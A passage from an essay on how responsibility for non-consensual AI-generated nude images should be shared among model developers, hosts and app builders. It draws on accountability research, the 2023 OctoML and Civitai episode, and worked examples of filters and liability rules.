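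A host can't escape blame by pointing to people who run the weights at home, but that is only a partial answer to the claim that home use makes filters futile. If removing the switch stopped no abuse, requiring hosts to remove it would achieve nothing. Evidence about who would move to another tool therefore still matters when deciding what to require of hosts.

Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive can be responsible for an employee's mistake without having foreseen that particular mistake, as long as mistakes of that kind were probable. He also recommends describing the result narrowly. One builder may well be responsible for running a photo editor without a filter, even though no single company is responsible for sexual deepfakes in general.

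### Why a chain of companies is harder

A builder, a host and a developer have no shared boss, unlike officials in one organisation, and may never have spoken to each other. Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability for computer systems in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, revisits them for machine learning. The problem she originally described was that many people contribute to one product. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) adds that each company in a chain now often keeps running its own part as a service after the product goes on sale.

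The "accountability horizon" is the point past which a company can't see along the chain. A company knows the businesses it deals with directly, perhaps those one step further on, and little beyond that. The host in the example knows the builder but may not know that the builder's app accepts photographs from the public, and the model's developer may not know that the app exists.

Some of the providers' ignorance about their customers is convenient for them. Cobbe and colleagues observe that AI providers typically make few checks on customers' identities or intentions, charge for each request, keep the right to change or withdraw the service, and disclaim liability for what results from its use. They don't offer a formula for dividing responsibility, but they insist that not every company in a chain is responsible, and that those that are don't all share responsibility equally or bear it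 for the whole chain.

Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who build AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. The interviewees readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but almost always thought someone elsewhere in the chain should prevent it. One compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer turns the pipe into gun barrels. Another, who built translation demos, thought the client was ultimately responsible. A technical lead whose colleagues had met most of their customers in person said that meeting customers this way "doesn't scale".

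The sample is small and includes only one woman, so it can't show how common these views are. It does help explain how a chain of well-meaning people could end up with nobody running a filter. But the pipe-maker comparison suits an upstream developer poorly, because an image model that undresses people produces the nude itself, while pipe-making equipment doesn't make guns.

Later work mostly agrees with this diagnosis. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment in which each participant can plausibly blame another. *No One to Blame* (2026) sorts such failures into nine categories and notes that responsibility can also be diluted within a single organisation when several teams or levels of management share it. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) finds that researchers have documented too few of the actual relationships between companies.

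*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes dividing responsibility according to each actor's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, while still holding the business that uses the AI responsible.

### Five tests

If we consider only the people and companies that helped cause a picture, and add foresight and profit to the list, we have five tests for choosing among them.

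The most obvious test of responsibility is who controls the safeguard. *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (Widder, Nafus and colleagues, 2022) reports that members of an open-source deepfake project said there was no point in building in a filter, because anyone could remove it from the code. One of the 11 interviewees recognised that apps running on a server were different, because whoever ran the server could filter the uploads. On a paid host with a switch, the host and the builder share control. The weakness of this test is that a company can give control away and then claim to have none. The deepfake developers had chosen the open licence they blamed for their lack of control. It is therefore fairer to ask who had control when the important choice was made.

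A company that knows about misuse and carries on has a much worse excuse than one that doesn't know. But if only knowledge counted, a host's safest policy would be not to look. Thompson's rule about negligent ignorance removes most of the advantage of not looking. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that "know your customer" checks, which are common in financial services, could help AI providers learn what customers intend, though these checks reveal only a step or two of the chain.

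A company that didn't know about the misuse may still have been able to foresee it. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) argues that the choices of developers and of the platforms that distribute models predictably shape patterns of misuse, and that a small number of capable image models can drive much of it. But foresight alone isn't enough to establish responsibility, because anyone who releases a general image model can foresee that somebody will misuse it, as can anyone who sells cameras. The likelihood of misuse in the particular product matters more. After AI Forensics' experiment, the builder of a public photo editor should expect people to try to undress someone with it, while the builder of a tool that turns text into company logos has much less reason to expect this.

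One argument for considering profit is that whoever takes the gains from a risky business should bear its losses. Suppose a host sells a million pictures at one cent each, and 1,000 of them are non-consensual intimate images (NCII). The host earns $10,000, but only $10 of this comes from abuse. Giving up the $10 would neither deter the host nor compensate anybody, so the test is useful only if it covers the host's whole business. Even then, profit is a better guide to who should pay than to who is at fault, because a volunteer with an unfiltered demo earns nothing and can do just as much harm, while the host's electricity supplier earns something from every picture.

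The last test is who can prevent the harm most cheaply, an idea the legal scholar Guido Calabresi made central to the economics of accidents in 1970. Suppose 200 builders use a host's switch, and each would have to spend $2,000 on a filter against NCII. If the host could install one for all of them for $50,000, leaving the job to the host would save $350,000. The saving shrinks if the host's filter blocks many harmless pictures, because the lost work counts as a cost.

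Taken literally, this test can also lead to the ugly conclusion that women are responsible, because the easiest precaution may be for them to keep their photographs off the internet. Thompson offers a way to reject this conclusion. When we choose one of many causes as the important one, we often rely on a judgement about what we expect of people, and there is nothing unexpected about posting a holiday photograph.

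### OctoML and Civitai

In December 2023, the host OctoML faced most of these questions in public. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, also let visitors generate pictures with them. It bought the pictures from OctoML, which ran the models on Amazon's servers. In the terms used here, Civitai was the application builder.

On 5 December, the technology news site 404 Media reported on leaked internal messages from OctoML. According to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*, OctoML executives had said the company was generating pictures for Civitai that "could be categorized as child pornography". Engadget's *Controversial AI image platform Civitai dropped by its cloud computing provider* adds that OctoML knew of sexual pictures of real people made without their consent. OctoML nonetheless decided to keep working with Civitai.

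On the day of the report, Civitai began to block prompts that combined certain celebrities' names with sexual terms, although 404 Media could still make sexual pictures of other celebrities. For prompts with mature themes, the site also began automatically applying an add-on that steers the model away from drawing children. By that evening the add-on's page showed a count of more than 1.4 million pictures, a rough indication of how many such prompts the site handled.

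OctoML then put its own filter on everything it generated for Civitai. The prompt "woman nude" now returned an error that named OctoML and linked to its contact form. A Civitai manager called the filter very conservative and expected it to block safe pictures too. Civitai told users to take their complaints to OctoML and started looking for another supplier. By Saturday 9 December, OctoML had ended the contract.

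OctoML could evidently have filtered the pictures much earlier, since it needed only days to do so once the story was out. The best reason to blame the company is that its actions didn't match what its executives wrote. Civitai shares the blame because it too could have introduced its safeguards sooner.

It is harder to say whether OctoML was right to end the contract. It stopped contributing to the abuse, but it also gave up the power to filter Civitai's pictures. On the Saturday, Civitai announced that it had found a possible replacement and that explicit generation could return the next day. A host that stays and filters may prevent more harm than one that leaves, but only if the customer accepts the filter. Civitai was already looking for a way around it.

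Other suppliers, such as payment processors, later had more visible influence. Civitai lost its credit card processor in May 2025, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*, so users could no longer buy the currency they spent to generate images. When Civitai banned models of real people that spring, it cited pressure from payment processors as well as new laws (404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*). Copies of such models remained available elsewhere afterward, as 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* showed.

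### Five cases

The tests give the same result for some uses of the switch and conflicting results for others. In each of the five cases below, the app edits photographs from the public and the model can produce convincing nudes.

| Who | Controls the safeguard? | Knows of misuse? | Could foresee it? | Profits? | Could prevent it cheaply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder with a better filter | Yes | Some, from what the filter catches | Yes, and acted on it | Yes | Already does |
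| Builder with no filter | Yes | Often not | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Host that offers the switch to anyone | Shares control with the builder | Often not | Yes | A little on each picture | Yes, for all customers |
| Host that approves accounts but never checks them | Shares control with the builder | Knows only what customers promised | Yes | A little on each picture | Yes, for approved accounts |
| Developer with only a detachable filter | Only before release | In general terms | Yes | Nothing from many copies | Partly, before release |

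Suppose the builder replaces the host's checker, which stopped 950 of every 1,000 attempts to undress someone, with a filter that stops 998. The colleague's picture is one of the two that get through. The builder helped cause it, but also made such pictures much rarer. It would be unreasonable to blame the builder for using the switch, unless it could have kept both filters without blocking many more harmless pictures. It still has to retest its filter and act on complaints. It may also be fair to make it pay, since it earns money from the app and the colleague doesn't. This reasoning applies only if the new filter is better at stopping abuse, for people of every skin colour, and not if it only reduces complaints from the builder's users.

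The builder that turns off the checker without replacing it is the easiest to blame, though with luck its fault can go unnoticed for a while. One such builder may get an abusive user in its first week, while another may never get one. Both failed in the same duty and deserve much the same criticism, but only the first has a victim to compensate.

A host that offers the switch to anyone treats careful and careless builders alike because it never finds out which they are. Leaving a setting to the builder is reasonable when a bad choice hurts only the builder, for example by making its pictures blurry. But turning off the safety checker puts people at risk who never agreed to it. The host could ask for evidence of a replacement filter or refuse the switch for uploaded photographs. If it does neither, it is at fault along with the builder.

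A host that approves accounts but never checks them afterward does more than a host that offers the switch to anyone, yet it can look worse because it has a file on every customer. In an invented example, 100 builders apply to turn the checker off, and 20 of them want to sell nudes of strangers. The host rejects 15 of those 20 and approves everyone else. Over the next year, 10 of the 80 honest builders drop their own filters to save money. The host now serves 15 accounts with no filter, half the 30 it would have served without an approval process, and regular tests could find many of those 15. The host is at fault for the builders that lapsed, because it took on the job of vetting them and then never checked them again. But blaming it more than a host that vets no one would give hosts a reason not to vet.

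Control and foresight lead to the most different conclusions about responsibility in the developer's case. The developer has little control after release, but it had full control before, and it could foresee that people would remove a filter that is easy to remove. It is therefore responsible for releasing a model that can produce images the filter would block, but not for every picture that others make with it.

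How much a model's developer is to blame depends on what else it could have done at the time. In 2022, prevention had a real drawback, as Stability AI's trouble with portraits showed. Developers now have better options, such as the extra safety training that Black Forest Labs uses. A developer that released a capable photo editor today with only a removable filter would have a much weaker excuse than the makers of the first Stable Diffusion had.

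### Sharing responsibility without diluting it

Blaming the host more does not mean blaming the builder less, unlike with a shared bill, where a larger share for one means a smaller share for the other. If a builder runs no filter and a host lets it turn off the safety checker without asking any questions, either could have prevented a harmful image, and neither is less at fault because the other also failed.

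Compensation has to add up to the victim's loss. Suppose the loss is $100,000, a court assigns 60 per cent to the builder, 30 per cent to the host and 10 per cent to the developer, and the builder is bankrupt. If each company pays only its own share, the victim gets $40,000. If the victim can collect the whole sum from any of them, the host may have to pay $100,000 and recover what it can from the others. That is hard on the host, but the first rule leaves the victim, the only blameless party, with $60,000 of the loss.

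On the legal site Jotwell, a review of Cobbe and colleagues' paper notes that the problem of many hands has already led to arguments for strict liability, under which a company pays without proof of fault. Hosts might then protect themselves by refusing all explicit pictures, including lawful ones. A compromise would be to let victims collect the whole sum only from companies that had failed in their own duties. A host that vetted and retested its customers would then never have to cover a bankrupt builder's share.

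Duties to prevent harm are the easiest to dilute when several companies share them. Suppose the developer, host and builder each have a safeguard that stops 90 per cent of abusive pictures, and their errors are unrelated. Only 1 in 1,000 abusive pictures would get past all three. If each company relaxes because the other two are there, and its safeguard stops only half, 125 in 1,000 would get through, more than the 100 that would get past a single careful company. In practice the errors are often related, and if the host and builder run the same classifier with the same threshold, the builder's copy adds nothing.

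Thompson recommends naming in advance the people who must watch for weaknesses in an organisation's structure and get them fixed. These people need enough independence to resist pressure and enough inside knowledge to see what is wrong. He admits it is ironic that this means "creating more hands", but each has a more precisely defined job.

Responsibility could be divided among the companies involved. The developer could be responsible for what the weights can do on the day of release and for publishing its tests. The host could be responsible for deciding which builders may use the switch and for retesting those builders, with a named manager in charge whose pay doesn't depend on sales. Each builder could be responsible for filtering its own users' requests and for being able to identify those users. If a builder then dropped its filter and the host never retested it, both would have failed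 in their own duties, and neither could use the other's failure as an excuse.

The colleague in the photograph can't tell which companies were involved, because the picture has no company's name on it. Every company in the chain should therefore have to pass a complaint along until it reaches whoever can trace the picture, so that the victim doesn't have to work out who that is.
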